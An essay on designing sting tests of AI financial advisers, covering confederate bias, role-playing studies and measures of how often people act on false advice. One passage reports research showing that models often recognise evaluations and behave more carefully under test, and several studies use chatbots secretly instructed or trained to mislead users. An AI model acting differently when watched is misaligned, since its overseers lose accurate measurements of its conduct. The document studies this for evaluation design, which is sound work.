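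In a sting, the confederate asks the adviser a question and then reacts to its answer. Asking is the safer part, as long as her question resembles an ordinary user's. Her reactions are riskier because she already knows the correct answer and may reveal it. A text chat reduces this risk, since the adviser can't see her nod or look puzzled, but the adviser can still read what she types. If she asks about the combined limit after a false answer, she has practically told the adviser what the mistake was.

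In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a related objection to audits of hiring discrimination, in which matched testers of different races applied for the same jobs. The testers knew what the study was about, and one who expected an employer to discriminate might seem colder or less keen in the interview and so help to produce that result. One answer was to send written applications from fictitious people, which removed the interview. A sting in a text chat can limit the same problem by scripting the tester's messages in advance.

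The objection applies more to testers who improvise than to those who ask a prewritten question. When Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance, the researchers knew they had planted an error, but that knowledge couldn't change a question they had already written. A confederate who improvises for ten minutes has many more chances to lead the adviser, and it may be impossible to tell from the transcript whether she meant to.

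### Can the adviser tell that it is a test?

A tester's knowledge can also give her away. Researchers who send actors to doctors as standardised patients usually try to measure this by asking the doctors afterwards whether they suspected anyone. In *Caught in the Act?* (2006), Franz and colleagues did this for 298 visits to American primary care doctors. The doctors unambiguously detected the actor in 5% of visits and had at least some suspicion in 23.6%. When they were highly suspicious, they referred the patient to a mental health professional more often, so detection seems to have changed at least part of the care.

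Participants who notice an experiment can badly distort its results, even if none of them admits to noticing. In an experiment on mortgage lending, researchers sent messages from fictitious borrowers and compared the replies that different kinds of borrower received. Estimated discrimination was two to three times larger in samples excluding repeated exposure to unusual identities. The researchers concluded that some recipients had probably noticed the experiment.

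AI systems can also distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models found tests harder to spot in chats than in tasks where an AI agent uses tools.

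There is also some evidence that models notice tests unprompted, rather than only when asked, and change their answers because of it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being tested reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI models. If something similar happened in a sting, the adviser would be more careful with confederates than with customers, and the confederate figure would be too low.

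However, those experiments used elaborate scenarios that put a model's honesty under pressure. A two-line question about an ISA gives an AI adviser far fewer signs that it is being tested, and most errors about tax rules are probably ordinary mistakes that extra caution would only partly prevent. I worry more about long scripted conversations in which the user supplies every fact in perfect order, never makes a typing error and then asks for something dangerous.

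A dentist may detect a test by remembering an actor he has seen before. A chatbot with no memory between conversations can receive the same message 1,000 times without any single conversation looking odd, but the company that runs it may notice the repetition in its logs. If testers publish their questions, the company could also correct those answers and leave similar errors in place. Testers can reduce both problems by spreading the conversations over time and keeping some questions unpublished.

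### Making the conversations more alike

The obvious remedy is to withhold the answer from the confederate. She would know only that she has paid £14,000 into an ISA and wants to pay in another £8,000, and a separate grader would decide whether the adviser's reply met the scripted rule. This should stop her from asking suspiciously well-aimed questions. The testers would have to check that she didn't already know the ISA rules, and she would still know she was taking part in a test.

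Researchers have found it hard to keep a confederate completely ignorant of a study's hypotheses. *Variation in Interactive Gestures by Visual Occlusion and Topic Complexity* describes an experiment on hand gestures that followed Kuhlen and Brennan's recommendations as far as possible. The confederate handled topic cards and a screen that were part of the experiment, so the researchers couldn't hide the hypotheses from her entirely. They also trained her over three months by discussing research on gesture, which probably added to her knowledge of the subject.

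Confederates also learn from repeated conversations. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* warns that its confederates had probably become practised, which may have made the conversations less authentic, even though neither they nor the experimenters knew which condition a participant was in. In a sting, a confederate who has heard four advisers explain the combined limit will know that the fifth is wrong. Testers would do better to recruit many people for one or two conversations each than to rely on a small, experienced team.

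A confederate who doesn't know the answer is no longer an informed confederate. When she asks for advice, she is in nearly the same position as Bean and colleagues' participants, who didn't know the answer but knew that the illness was imaginary. Her conversations would give the testers a better estimate of how often people like her receive false advice.

Testers could also keep their informed confederates but give them opening messages that real users wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tried a version of this with simulated users. They trained copies of one AI assistant, each through conversations with a different simulated user, and compared the copies on tasks from real users. The copy whose simulated user began with real opening messages won 55.2% of comparisons with the copy whose simulated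 user made up every message. It lost 60.0% of comparisons with another copy, whose simulated user had been trained on real users' messages from whole conversations.

These figures measure how good the trained assistants were, not what advice a tester would get, so they are only indirect evidence. They suggest that a realistic first message helps and that later messages matter too. A confederate may start with a real user's vague question but stop imitating that user as soon as the adviser asks for details, giving a complete set of facts in two tidy sentences.

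Real messages can also be too vague to have a right answer. Testers can't mark "can I have another ISA?" as a question about overpaying unless they attach it to a particular saver with particular savings. Bean and colleagues have published the data from their experiment, in which each conversation belongs to a scenario with agreed answers. Testers could send the participants' opening messages to newer models and see how much the advice has improved. They couldn't just replay the rest of each conversation, because a participant's second message may make no sense after a different reply.

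Fixed wording stops a confederate from steering the conversation, but the result then depends on the wording chosen. If Bean and colleagues had sent GPT-4o only the headache message that mentioned the sudden onset, they might have concluded that it handles this emergency well. Sending only the message without that detail could have led them to the opposite conclusion. Testers need a range of fixed messages for each problem, which omit important facts or contain false assumptions about as often as ordinary users' messages do.

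Testers can then compare their confederates' transcripts with those of uninformed users. For example, they could count how often users include each necessary fact in their first message, ask a leading question, or challenge the reply. But matching these counts more closely does not guarantee that the adviser will treat both groups the same way. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for one simulated customer, telling it to reveal information gradually and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. Yet the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the mismatch between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

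The most direct check is to have a modest number of uninformed people put the same problems to the same adviser, and have graders compare the replies with those the confederates received, without knowing which group each conversation came from. If confederates received confident false advice in 50% of conversations and uninformed people received it in 65%, the testers would know that the confederates' rate was too low to represent ordinary users. Nobody would need to act on the advice, because the comparison uses only the conversations.

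## Can people who know the advice is false act out what a misled person would do?

Even if a confederate got exactly the advice that an ordinary saver would get, the testers would still have to decide whether that saver would have paid in the £8,000. They can set a fixed rule in advance or leave it to the confederate's judgement. In the second case, she reads the reply, tries to forget the real limit, and does what she thinks she would have done if she had believed the adviser.

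Her knowledge could make her more or less likely to go ahead. She knows the payment isn't real, so she may "pay" more readily than someone with £8,000 at stake. But she also knows the advice is wrong, so she may find the adviser's reasoning less convincing than a saver would, and hold back too often. There is hardly any evidence on which effect is stronger with AI advisers. Psychologists, however, argued for years about whether informed role-players could replace deceived participants, and some ran experiments to test this.

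### Imagining a scene and taking part in one

By the 1960s, social psychologists routinely misled the people they studied. In *Human use of human subjects*, Kelman (1967) proposed role-playing as a possible alternative, in which researchers would tell participants the truth about an experiment and ask them to behave as if the situation were real. According to *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience* (Geller, 1975), Kelman pointed to successful simulations of international relations and wanted researchers to use people's willingness to cooperate instead of bypassing it.

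Two years later, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman objected that role-players can only guess how people behave. In his view, relying on them usually meant going back to a time when "intuition and consensus took the place of data". If a researcher describes an experiment to a class and asks what the students would do, their answers reflect their theory of human behaviour, which may be wrong. Stanley Milgram had already found that both Yale students and psychiatrists failed to predict the results of his obedience experiments.

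Supporters of role-playing replied that imagining a scene is very different from taking part in it. Don Mixon, who used role-playing to study obedience, called these non-active and active role-playing. In the ISA case, a non-active role-player would read a transcript and say whether she would make the payment. An active one would hold the conversation herself, with a mock account open in front of her, and then pay or not. Geller notes that Freedman, when he wrote his critique, knew of no study that had put informed participants through a whole experiment with all its props.

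Mixon thought the predictions were bad because researchers' descriptions had left out things that real participants could see and hear. When he described the obedience experiment in different ways, predicted obedience ranged from zero to 90%. This may explain why some predictions fail, but a tester who wants to use predictions in place of an experiment can't tell which description is right without already knowing the true figure.

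Taking part doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, asked how Mixon could know that his participants were obeying an order and not just acting. Observers saw only that people pressed a lever, or pretended to. Signs of emotion don't settle the question, because people can also scream or cry in a drama therapy session. Similarly, a confederate who clicks "pay" may have found the adviser persuasive, or she may be doing what she thinks a gullible saver would do.

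### Obedience with nobody deceived

Milgram's experiments are a hard test for role-players because the results surprised so many people. Each participant acted as a teacher and had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but the participant didn't know that. The learner protested, screamed and eventually fell silent, while an experimenter told the participant to carry on. In the version that Geller took as a baseline, 65% of participants went all the way to 450 volts.

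Two early role-playing studies came close to that figure. In 1970, O'Leary and colleagues had participants read extracts from Milgram's own account of his method, and 70% of them went to the end. In Mixon's version, six of ten men did. But Mixon used a paper shock machine and read out the parts of both the experimenter and the learner himself. His results with other groups ranged from 40% to 100%. Given that range and only ten people in each group, one result near 65% is weak evidence.

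Geller ran a larger and more realistic test using Milgram's original equipment. A "project director", who stayed out of the role-play, told each of 91 men that the shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Each man then tried to behave as if everything were real, while a colleague of the director played the experimenter.

Geller did this for three versions of the experiment. In one, the experimenter stayed in the room. In another, he left and gave his orders by telephone. In the third, the experimenter stayed, but the learner had agreed to take part only if he could stop when he wanted.

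| Version | Milgram's deceived participants who went to 450 volts | Geller's role-players who went to 450 volts | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65% of 40 | 52% of 31 | −13 |
| Experimenter on the telephone | 22.5% of 40 | 33% of 30 | +11 |
| Learner had asked to be able to stop | 40% of 40 | 50% of 30 | +10 |

None of the three differences was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out large ones. With the experimenter in the room, the role-players' true rate could have been anywhere from about 36 percentage points below that of Milgram's participants to about 10 points above it. Geller also recruited his participants in Manhattan about 14 years after Milgram's experiments, so the studies differed in more than role-playing.

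Taken at face value, the figures suggest that Geller's role-players responded less to changes in the situation than Milgram's participants did. Having the experimenter give orders by telephone lowered obedience by 42.5 points among Milgram's participants but by only 18 among Geller's. The learner's request lowered it by 25 points among Milgram's participants and by less than 2 among Geller's. Chance could account for much of the gap between the two groups. Still, a researcher with only the role-players' results would have judged the telephone's effect to be less than half as large, and might have concluded that the learner's request made no difference.

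Geller expected the men who became most involved in the scene to behave most like deceived participants. To measure involvement, two judges watched videotapes and rated each man's posture, his voice and how seriously he treated the procedure. In the most involved third, the obedience rates for the three versions were 50%, 22% and 40%, and in the least involved third they were 70%, 56% and 70%. Geller thought the least involved men kept pressing the lever because they never forgot that nobody was getting hurt. A confederate with a mock account also knows that nobody will be harmed, and so has the same reason to click "pay".

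The explanation is plausible, but each of these groups contained only nine or ten men. With the experimenter in the room, 70% of the least involved men obeyed and 50% of the most involved did, so the least involved were closer to Milgram's 65%. It would also be hard to select good role-players for a sting. In two of the three versions, the judges' ratings had almost no correlation with how involved the men said they had felt. A questionnaire on role-playing ability that the men filled in beforehand didn't significantly improve predictions of who would obey.

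Geller also asked the men whether they would have acted the same way if they had believed the shocks were real. Of the 40 in this analysis who had gone to 450 volts, 19 said "not at all the same" and only two said "exactly the same". These answers are predictions too, so they may be wrong. But they are a good reason to ask a confederate the same question after each conversation, particularly if she has just pretended to pay in £8,000.

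### Orne's simulating subjects

The psychiatrist Martin Orne used informed participants for a different purpose, to learn what participants infer from an experiment's setting. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) called the cues that reveal what a researcher hopes to find "demand characteristics". These include the instructions, the procedure, the experimenter's manner and rumours about the study. Volunteers generally want an experiment to succeed, so they may follow such cues without quite noticing.

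Orne developed his method to study hypnosis and explains it in *The simulation of hypnosis* (1971). He chose people who had tried and failed several times to enter hypnosis. One researcher asked each of them to pretend to be an excellent hypnotic subject, but gave no hints about how such a subject behaves. The simulator then went to a hypnotist, who knew that some people would be faking but not which ones. The first researcher had also told the simulators that the hypnotist would stop if he caught them, so if he carried on, they could take it as a sign of success.

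The simulators needed a hypnotist who didn't know they were faking. In early attempts, they performed for someone who did know, and they smiled with embarrassment and asked, "Am I doing all right?" Once they had somebody to fool, they did so well that Orne couldn't reliably tell them from hypnotised people. He watched simulators perform for his colleagues and noted about a dozen obvious mistakes, but he was no better at spotting the fakers when he was the hypnotist again.

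This gives reason to doubt that an ordinary confederate can act as a misled person would. The testers know she is a confederate, so when she decides whether to "pay", she is in much the same position as Orne's embarrassed early simulators. She might act the part better if the testers asked her to pass as a naive participant in front of a colleague who doesn't know which group she is in.

If simulators behave just like hypnotised people, the setting must contain enough cues for someone who isn't hypnotised to work out what to do. It doesn't follow that the hypnotised people were also working it out. Orne illustrated this with a sedative, sodium amytal. Suppose researchers show people three sleeping capsules and ask them to take a concentration test as if they had swallowed the capsules. They will probably do badly, as people who really took the drug would, but that wouldn't mean the drug doesn't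 work.

Orne and Scheibe also showed that the cues could have real effects. Earlier researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds began to hallucinate about two-thirds of the way through a study, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. Orne and Scheibe left people for four hours in a well-lit room with food, water and an optional task, so there was essentially no deprivation. One group first had a medical examination, signed a release form, and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a red "panic button". The other group was told they were controls. The medical preparations alone produced many of the symptoms that earlier researchers had blamed on sensory deprivation, although the study did not test what real deprivation does.

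Suppose that, in a sting with a mock account, 60 of 100 naive savers make the £8,000 payment, and so do 60 of 100 simulators, who know the true limit but have been told to pass as naive. The naive savers may have paid because the adviser misled them, because the testers showed them a payment page and seemed to expect them to pay, or because they assumed that no researcher would let them come to harm. Participants in Orne's studies made that last assumption when they agreed to do dangerous-looking tasks, such as picking up a poisonous snake. The matching figures don't show which of these reasons applied. They also don't show that the adviser steered the simulators, who knew the limit and were trying to look misled.

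A difference between the groups would be more informative. If only 20 of the 100 simulators paid, the payment page probably didn't make the expected action obvious, and the adviser would be a likelier cause of the 60 naive payments. But the simulators might just have been bad at guessing. To measure the advice's effect, the testers would still need a baseline from naive savers who saw the same page without the advice.

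Orne therefore disagreed with Kelman about how to use informed participants. He valued them for finding flaws in an experiment, but thought it dangerous to treat their behaviour as evidence of what people do in real life.

### Asking about a typical person

Conformity experiments give a clearer comparison because the participant has a simple choice between a right answer and the group's wrong one. In 1970, Willis and Willis found that role-players who knew everything about the study agreed more with a competent partner than with a less competent one, as deceived participants did. But the role-players did not reproduce a subtler pattern, in which the partner's competence should have mattered more when participants treated their partner's answers as information. In 1972, Wahl had more success with a similar experiment.

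In the same year as Willis and Willis, Horowitz and Rothschild compared two groups of role-players. One group knew the details of the deception, while the other knew only that the researchers would mislead them in some way. Only the second group behaved like deceived participants. An informed confederate in a sting knows the details, so she resembles the first group.

A more recent study, Sakai's (2012) *Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior*, suggests that it may be better to ask people about somebody else. It used a video recording of a 1986 conformity experiment at Sapporo University in Japan. The original participants said which of three lines matched another line. On 12 trials, they answered after hearing most of their group give the same wrong answer, and 38.2% of their answers on those trials were wrong.

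Sakai showed 108 students at the same university the video, which was filmed from the point of view of a participant who answers sixth in a group of seven. He told 96 of them the true purpose of the experiment and explained that the other people in the group were confederates. Half of these 96 had to answer as if they were really taking part, and the other half had to give the answers they thought a typical student of their own sex would give. The remaining 12 received no explanation and answered for themselves.

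| Who answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original participants in 1986 | 38.2% |
| Students answering for a typical student | 38.2% |
| Students role-playing a participant | 12.7% |
| Students answering for themselves, with no explanation | 6.3% |

The first two rows match very closely, but this is partly luck. With 48 students in the group, the margin of error on the typical-student figure is about 7 points either way. The number of wrong answers per person also varied less among students answering for a typical student, with a standard deviation of 2.79, compared with 4.15 among the original participants. People asked about a typical person tend to describe someone fairly average, so their answers may be a poor guide to the people who give in every time or never.

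Sakai's role-players made only a third as many errors as the original participants. He suggested that they may not have wanted to look like people who give in to unreasonable pressure. Results from two small groups in the obedience studies fit that idea. Eleven of Geller's recruits turned out to know about Milgram's research, and four of them (36%) went to 450 volts, compared with 52% of those who didn't know. The figure was 40% among Mixon's graduate students who knew the research. A confederate who knows that a sting tests gullibility has a similar reason to show that she wouldn't have fallen for it.

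Testers could easily follow Sakai by asking confederates, "Out of 100 savers who got this reply, how many would make the payment?" as well as, "Would you have made it?" The first question doesn't require anyone to admit to being gullible. However, Sakai's students knew they were watching a conformity experiment with hired confederates, which was a strong hint that many people conform. Sakai also left open whether the method would work for other behaviour, such as obedience, and people's failure to predict Milgram's results suggests that it might not.

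His role-players also just watched a screen and wrote down answers, with no group around them to disagree with. The low 12.7% figure is therefore better evidence against imagining a scene than against the more active role-playing that Mixon and Geller had in mind.

### When the stakes become real

People also misjudge how they would react to unpleasant situations. In 2001, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked some women to imagine being asked sexually harassing questions in a job interview, and had others face such questions in what they believed was a real interview. The women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry and confront the interviewer, but those who experienced it were more likely to feel afraid and tended to respond politely.

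Kerry Kawakami and colleagues found something similar in 2009 when they studied reactions to racism. People who imagined hearing a racist remark predicted that they would be upset and would avoid the person who made it. People who actually heard the remark were less upset and more willing to work with that person than the first group had predicted.

Both studies asked people to predict their behavior rather than act it out, and in both, the people predicting overestimated how much they would resist. A confederate who reads a confident false answer and says "I would have checked that" may be making the same mistake. Questioning an adviser in the middle of a task takes some effort, which she doesn't have to make when she only imagines doing it.

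Role-players can also resist too little. In 2007, Stuart Schechter and colleagues tested whether people would still log in to a bank's website when its security signs were missing or it showed a warning. Some participants played a role and used passwords the researchers supplied, while others used their own passwords and accounts. The role-players took more risks. Of these comparisons, this is probably the closest to the ISA case, because the decision concerned money and the participants were at a computer. It suggests a confederate with a mock account would be too quick to pay, even if she played the part conscientiously.

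Older experiments with robots show how much the setting can matter. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire emergency in a building, and people followed a robot towards an exit even though some had just watched it make navigation mistakes. In the group's earlier studies, which used a virtual building on a computer, people were less willing to follow a robot that had already made mistakes. The virtual studies would therefore have underestimated how many people would follow a faulty robot in the staged emergency.

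Participants in the virtual studies knew there was no fire, but they didn't have to pretend to believe the robot, so that comparison isn't between informed and naive participants. The physical and virtual emergencies also differed in more than their apparent danger, and Orne would have asked whether the participants trusted the researchers to keep them safe. A ten-year-old experiment with a robot shouldn't be used to estimate how often people trust today's AI advisers, but it does show that removing the danger can make people more cautious as well as less.

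### No constant error to subtract

These experiments don't provide a fixed amount that testers could add to the confederate figure to correct for role-players' caution, because the role-players erred in opposite directions. Sakai's role-players made too few errors, by 25.5 points, while the role-players with bank passwords took too many risks.

Even a correction based on a gap measured in the same laboratory can make role-players' results less accurate. With the experimenter in the room, Geller's role-players were 13 percentage points less obedient than Milgram's participants. In the telephone version, 33% of the role-players obeyed, compared with 22.5% of Milgram's participants, so adding 13 points would raise an estimate that was already too high to 47%.

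The direction of the error probably depends on what the role-player has to ignore. People tend to take too many risks when they have to ignore that a loss is imaginary, and to resist too much when they have to ignore that other people's answers are wrong or that giving in would look foolish. A confederate in the ISA case has to ignore all three at once, so it is hard to guess even whether her figure is too high or too low.

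Role-players reproduce the direction of a large effect more reliably than its size. Those in Geller's study became less obedient when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, as Milgram's participants had, and those in the study by Willis and Willis conformed more to a competent partner. But role-players sometimes fail to reproduce even the direction. In 1967, Greenberg asked students in a classroom to pretend they were about to take part in an experiment with electric shocks, hoping to repeat a finding that anxious people seek company. The instructions meant to make some students more anxious than others didn't produce the expected difference, which appeared only when he grouped the students by how anxious they said they felt.

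Emotion is harder to act out than a choice between two options. Holmes and Bennett found in 1974 that role-players could report the anxiety that deceived participants reported, but didn't show the accompanying physical responses. Some role-players in the obedience studies did sigh, tremble or laugh nervously, but O'Leary and colleagues saw much less of this than Milgram had, and some of their participants showed no nervousness at all. Worry about missing a deadline might lead a saver to overlook a mistake and pay in the £8,000, but a confederate can say she is worried without being any more likely to overlook it.

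Testers could reasonably use role-playing confederates to check whether savers are likely to make fewer payments after a hedged answer than after a confident one, but not to estimate how many fewer. They should be even more cautious about using confederates for questions such as whether a warning protects first-time savers more than experienced ones. A confederate would have to act out both kinds of saver, each with and without the warning, and get the differences between all four cases right.

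## What does a naive participant's uptake figure mean?

The naive uptake figure is the share of naive participants who take the wrong action after consulting the adviser. It is evidence of behaviour because nobody decided in advance what they would do. For example, a naive saver who reads that each ISA has its own £20,000 limit can pay in the £8,000, pay in half of it, or look up the rule first.

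The uptake figure doesn't show why participants acted. Some of the savers who overpaid believed the adviser, others had already decided to overpay, and a few may not have read past the first line of the reply. The testers can't tell these groups apart from the transcripts, so they need the no-advice baseline.

### Subtracting the people who would have done it anyway

Net uptake is the naive figure minus the no-advice baseline. In the earlier example, 30% of savers overpaid with the adviser and 12% without it, so net uptake is 18 percentage points. Chance affects both groups, so the margin of error is larger than for either figure alone. With 100 people in each group, it is about 11 points either way, so the true effect could be from 7 to 29 points.

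The clearest published example is an experiment on fund fees in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). It asked people to set up a savings plan and then choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. The first fund took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final balance, while the second took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, someone investing 100 units at a time keeps (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units of each payment in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 in the second. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the second fund is better for this investor however the index performs. The first fund is better for anyone investing 66 units or less at a time.

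This gave every participant a right answer that didn't depend on taste or luck but wasn't obvious. Some participants chose without advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund.

| Advice | Investors who chose the worse fund |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 65.6% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 12.8% |

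With the chatbot's advice, 65.6% of naive participants chose the worse fund. Without advice, 36.3% of investors chose it, so net uptake is 65.6 − 36.3 = 29.3 points. The naive figure therefore overstates how many investors the chatbot misled. The effect is still large, because the share who chose the better fund fell by nearly half, from 63.7% without advice to 34.4% with it.

The last row of the table compares wrong advice with right advice, a difference of 52.8 points. A company deciding whether to fix its adviser's mistakes should look at this larger number, since its customers will use the adviser either way. Net uptake is more relevant to someone asking whether people would be better off without the adviser. "Without the adviser" still needs defining, because a saver with no chatbot would probably look online, as most of Bean and colleagues' control group did.

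Greubel and colleagues randomly assigned which fund the chatbot promoted, so the 52.8-point difference comes from a randomised comparison. The comparison behind the 29.3 points is slightly weaker because they ran the no-advice group and the chatbot groups on different days. Adjusting for differences between the groups moved that estimate only to 30.2.

The same design can show whether a warning helps. In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to the investor's bank and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. In this version, 64.8% of investors chose the worse fund, almost the same share as before. When human participants without financial training gave the advice, and earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting, the share was 51.2%. That is a net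 uptake of about 15 points, half the chatbot's.

Net uptake can understate how many people the advice misled, because it subtracts those whom the advice kept from making the error. A false answer may seem so odd to some savers that they look up the rule, and a few of them would otherwise have overpaid. If, among 100 savers, the advice causes 20 overpayments and prevents two, net uptake is 18 points, even though the advice misled 20 people.

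### When the decision is a matter of degree

Many decisions aren't a choice between acting and not acting. A saver also has to decide how much to pay in, and an adviser may shift that amount without persuading her completely. Researchers measure such shifts with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that she moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}.$$

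Suppose the saver first plans to pay in £4,000. The adviser tells her she can pay in all £8,000, and she settles on £7,000. She has moved £3,000 of a possible £4,000, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it exactly scores 1.

Her true remaining allowance is £6,000, so she has overpaid by £1,000. Had she given the advice a weight of 0.5, she would have paid in exactly £6,000 and broken no rule. Testers therefore can't work out from an average weight how many savers overpaid, and they should publish the amounts as well. To calculate the weight, they also have to ask for a first answer, which may make people more reluctant to change it.

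In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to pensions. They recruited 400 employees in South Korea who already had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. Each person divided an imaginary balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then revise the allocation. A bonus of 500 to 30,000 won depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

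Of the 400, 323 (81%) changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. With eleven products, a person can move towards the advice and sideways at the same time, so the researchers counted only the part of the move that went in the recommended direction. If *w* is the list of original percentages, *v* the final list and *r* the recommendation, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{(v-w)\cdot(r-w)}{\lVert r-w\rVert^{2}}.$$

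People who revised their answers moved an average of 0.51 of the way toward the advice. The average was 0.41 when the researchers included those who had changed nothing. Reporting that 81% "followed" the advice would hide that a typical reviser moved only halfway toward it.

Even the 0.41 may overstate the AI's influence. Anyone who gets a second look at a pension may spot something to change, and Choi and colleagues had no group that revised without advice. But they did randomly assign people to either a risky or a cautious recommendation. If everyone had copied the recommendation, the two groups' average portfolios would have differed as much as the recommendations did. The actual difference was about 37% of that, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points. Changes that people would have made anyway should be about equally common in both groups, so they cancel out of this comparison.

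Testers could use this method if they can't recruit a no-advice group. They could advise each saver to pay one of two amounts, chosen at random, and compare what the two groups pay. The difference would show how strongly the advice affects payments, but not how many savers would have overpaid without it.

Neither pension recommendation was wrong. The experiment took place in spring 2024, when people had less experience with AI advice, and it showed everyone a table of their own percentages next to the AI's. Chatbot users rarely see such a comparison, and it may have encouraged compromise.

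### When people report their own actions

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, describes a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

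Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said yes, but so did 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies. The first figure alone would therefore overstate the conversation's influence.

The difference of about 16 points isn't net uptake, because GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. A person who tried a new board game could truthfully say that she had followed it. To calculate net uptake, the researchers would have needed to measure the same action in both groups. For example, they could have asked everyone whether they had updated their CV in the past three weeks, then compared people the chatbot had advised to do so with similar people it hadn't.

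The hobby group does show how easily a high figure can arise. People may readily take up small suggestions, or readily say that they have. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Either way, the raw figure of 75.6% would have looked much more alarming without a control group.

The advice was also mostly sound. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and an automatic filter checked every message and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them. The trial therefore can't show whether people follow false advice as often as sound advice. Sound advice often matches what a person already means to do, such as going to bed earlier, though false guidance about an ISA may fit a saver's plans equally well.

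### Advice that people liked but didn't follow

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no discussion.

People rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a human adviser (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40).

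This isn't strong evidence that the AI had no effect. Judging from the published statistics, it could have reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1. The AI also wasn't trying to push people in any particular direction. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. In 87% of its conversations, it affirmed what the person was already doing or planning. When the researchers asked the same model how it would split the money itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, so its own choices were a poor guide to the advice it gave people.

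An adviser that mostly agrees with people will change few of their decisions, whether or not they trust it. In a sting, a saver adds nothing to net uptake if the adviser confirms a mistake the saver already held, as with the question about a £25,000 ISA allowance. Only a comparison with correct advice would show that the adviser missed a chance to prevent the overpayment.

### A chatbot that someone had tampered with

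The experiment closest to a sting with naive participants is also the smallest. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, told 15 people that they were testing a new chatbot for computer security. Each person set up passwords, a firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks on a Windows computer, as five separate tasks in varying order. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters because "modern practices no longer require long passwords".

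Eight of the 15 participants carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. The computer recorded what people did, so the researchers didn't have to rely on anyone's account. Few studies of AI advice come as close to observing whether people act on false guidance.

The results from 15 people show that people can act on an AI adviser's false guidance, but give only a rough estimate of how often. Eight of the 15 (53%) did so, and the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The researchers reported that people trusted bad advice on antivirus software more than bad advice on encryption. Each person received bad advice on only two of the five topics, so that comparison is based on about six people per topic.

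The study also had no baseline group that set up the computer alone. Some people choose weak passwords or switch off the screen lock without any encouragement, so nobody can calculate net uptake from the naive figure of eight out of 15. A follow-up could easily fix this by having half the participants keep the good chatbot for all five tasks.

Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Sabour and colleagues among the evidence that models instructed to push people in one direction can influence their judgements and decisions. In such experiments, someone has directed the AI to promote the wrong answer, whereas an ordinary mistake about ISA limits comes from a system designed to give the right one. An ordinary mistake may come with weaker arguments or sound just as confident, so an uptake figure from a deliberately manipulative adviser shouldn't be used as the figure for an adviser that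 merely makes mistakes.

### Putting money on the answer

Participants who lose nothing by being wrong may accept advice they would otherwise question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could answer or decline, and some had access to the AI's advice.

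In three of the experiments, the researchers also gave some participants $0.10 for each correct answer and took away $0.10 for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions that people got wrong, calculated by subtracting the published averages for correct answers and refusals from 100% and rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Wrong answers without AI | Wrong answers with AI | Difference |
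|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | No | 55% | 89% | 34 points |
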